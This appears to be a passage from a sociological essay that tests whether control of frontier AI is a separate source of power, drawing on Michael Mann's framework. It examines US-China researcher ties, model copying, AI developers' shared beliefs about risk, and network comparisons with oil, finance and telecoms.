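| Researchers | Yes | Universities, pay, visas and political mistrust |
| Joint commitments | Occasionally | The Chinese company Zhipu signed safety commitments that Britain and South Korea organized in 2024 |
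| Training methods | Yes | Published papers, and copying without the developer's consent |

Researchers are the strongest human tie across national borders. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, people with first degrees from Chinese universities made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with American first degrees. National divisions also affect where researchers work. Shunyu Yao, who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's description of China as an adversary.

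Ties cross national borders most freely through channels that AI holders do not control, such as published weights, distillation and what researchers know. Ties that a company or government can still block, such as investment and access to closed models, mostly stop at the border. This counts against the idea that AI control creates a network with its own reach.

The divide between the United States and China also brings the American companies closer together. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum about Chinese attempts to copy their models. All three have a commercial reason to stop the copying, and the American government wants them to.

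*The European dynamic* (Mann, 2009) describes a similar pattern in Europe, where the loose medieval federation, which had no head, gave way over several centuries to networks that followed the major states, their colonies and their spheres of influence. Gulf investors and the allied organizations that received Mythos similarly fit into an American sphere. But economic power was also divided between states, and Mann did not conclude that it was merely a branch of political power. The US-Chinese border therefore shows that states can cut the AI network in two, but AI control could still be a separate source of power inside each half.

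### What AI developers believe

AI developers in different countries may share beliefs even when no money or contracts connect them. Many leading developers believe that AI will soon exceed human abilities and could escape human control. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Axios quoted Pachocki's view that "no lab" had solved the problem of keeping AI under control well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. DeepSeek says that its goal is artificial general intelligence, so at least the ambition exists in both the United States and China.

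Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, trace the politics of some of AI's backers to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that expected technology to free a rich elite from taxes and democratic control. The investor Peter Thiel, who backed OpenAI and co-founded Palantir, has called it the most influential book he has read. But in a preface to the book, Thiel argued that AI favours centralized states and that cryptocurrency is the technology of freedom, so the book does not easily explain why he invests in AI. Gane and Burrows say they are tracing affinities, not showing that the ideas caused anything. Their evidence also concerns investors more than the people who build the models.

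Schroeder explains that Mann distinguishes two forms of ideological power: transcendent power, like Christianity, which connects people across existing organizations, and immanent morale, which strengthens an existing organization. Developers' beliefs seem to do both. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, even though their own employers could gain from Anthropic's exclusion. But a shared fear of losing control of AI has not led developers to agree on policy. In the midterms, OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides of the argument over regulation.

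Even a strong network of believers would not support the independence hypothesis, because influence through shared beliefs is ideological power. To show more than ideological power, an investigator would need to find officials who rejected those beliefs but still gave way because they needed the model.

### Comparing AI with oil, finance and telecoms

Companies in a concentrated industry usually have many ties with one another. *Introduction to social network methods* defines density as the share of possible ties that exist. In the investment table, 12 of 15 possible ties exist, a density of 0.8. This is unremarkable because I chose the organizations in the table for having such ties, and a few very large firms can easily reach a density that would be impossible among a thousand small ones.

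In 1928 British, French, Dutch and American oil interests jointly owned the Iraq Petroleum Company and agreed not to compete with it for oil across much of the former Ottoman Empire. Their network was dense, crossed borders and restrained its members, and historians readily describe it as economic power. In 2011 Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston studied 43,060 transnational corporations and found that 147 of them, mostly financial companies, controlled nearly 40 percent of the total value through shareholdings.

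The comparison with telecoms is the most damaging to the independence hypothesis. Verizon and several Chinese state-owned carriers jointly built an undersea cable that connected the United States and China in 2008. No frontier laboratories from the two countries share a comparable asset, so an ordinary industry reached further across this border than frontier AI does now.

A fair comparison would use similarly concentrated industries, take the same number of leading companies from each, and record the same kinds of tie. The investigator would calculate each industry's E-I index by country and compare it with the value expected by chance, then check whether two AI holders were more likely to have a tie than two other companies with the same wealth, nationality and shared investors. Any densely connected industry will have many ties, so only ties beyond those found among similar companies would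 support independence.

A simpler check is whether companies that fall behind the frontier but remain rich keep their ties to the leading labs. Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, still have money, chips and friends in government, but their models are no longer among the strongest. If OpenAI and Anthropic stop sharing safety findings with them and leave them out of talks on capability limits, those ties probably depended on AI control. If Meta and SpaceX are still included for years, wealth and political standing explain the ties better.
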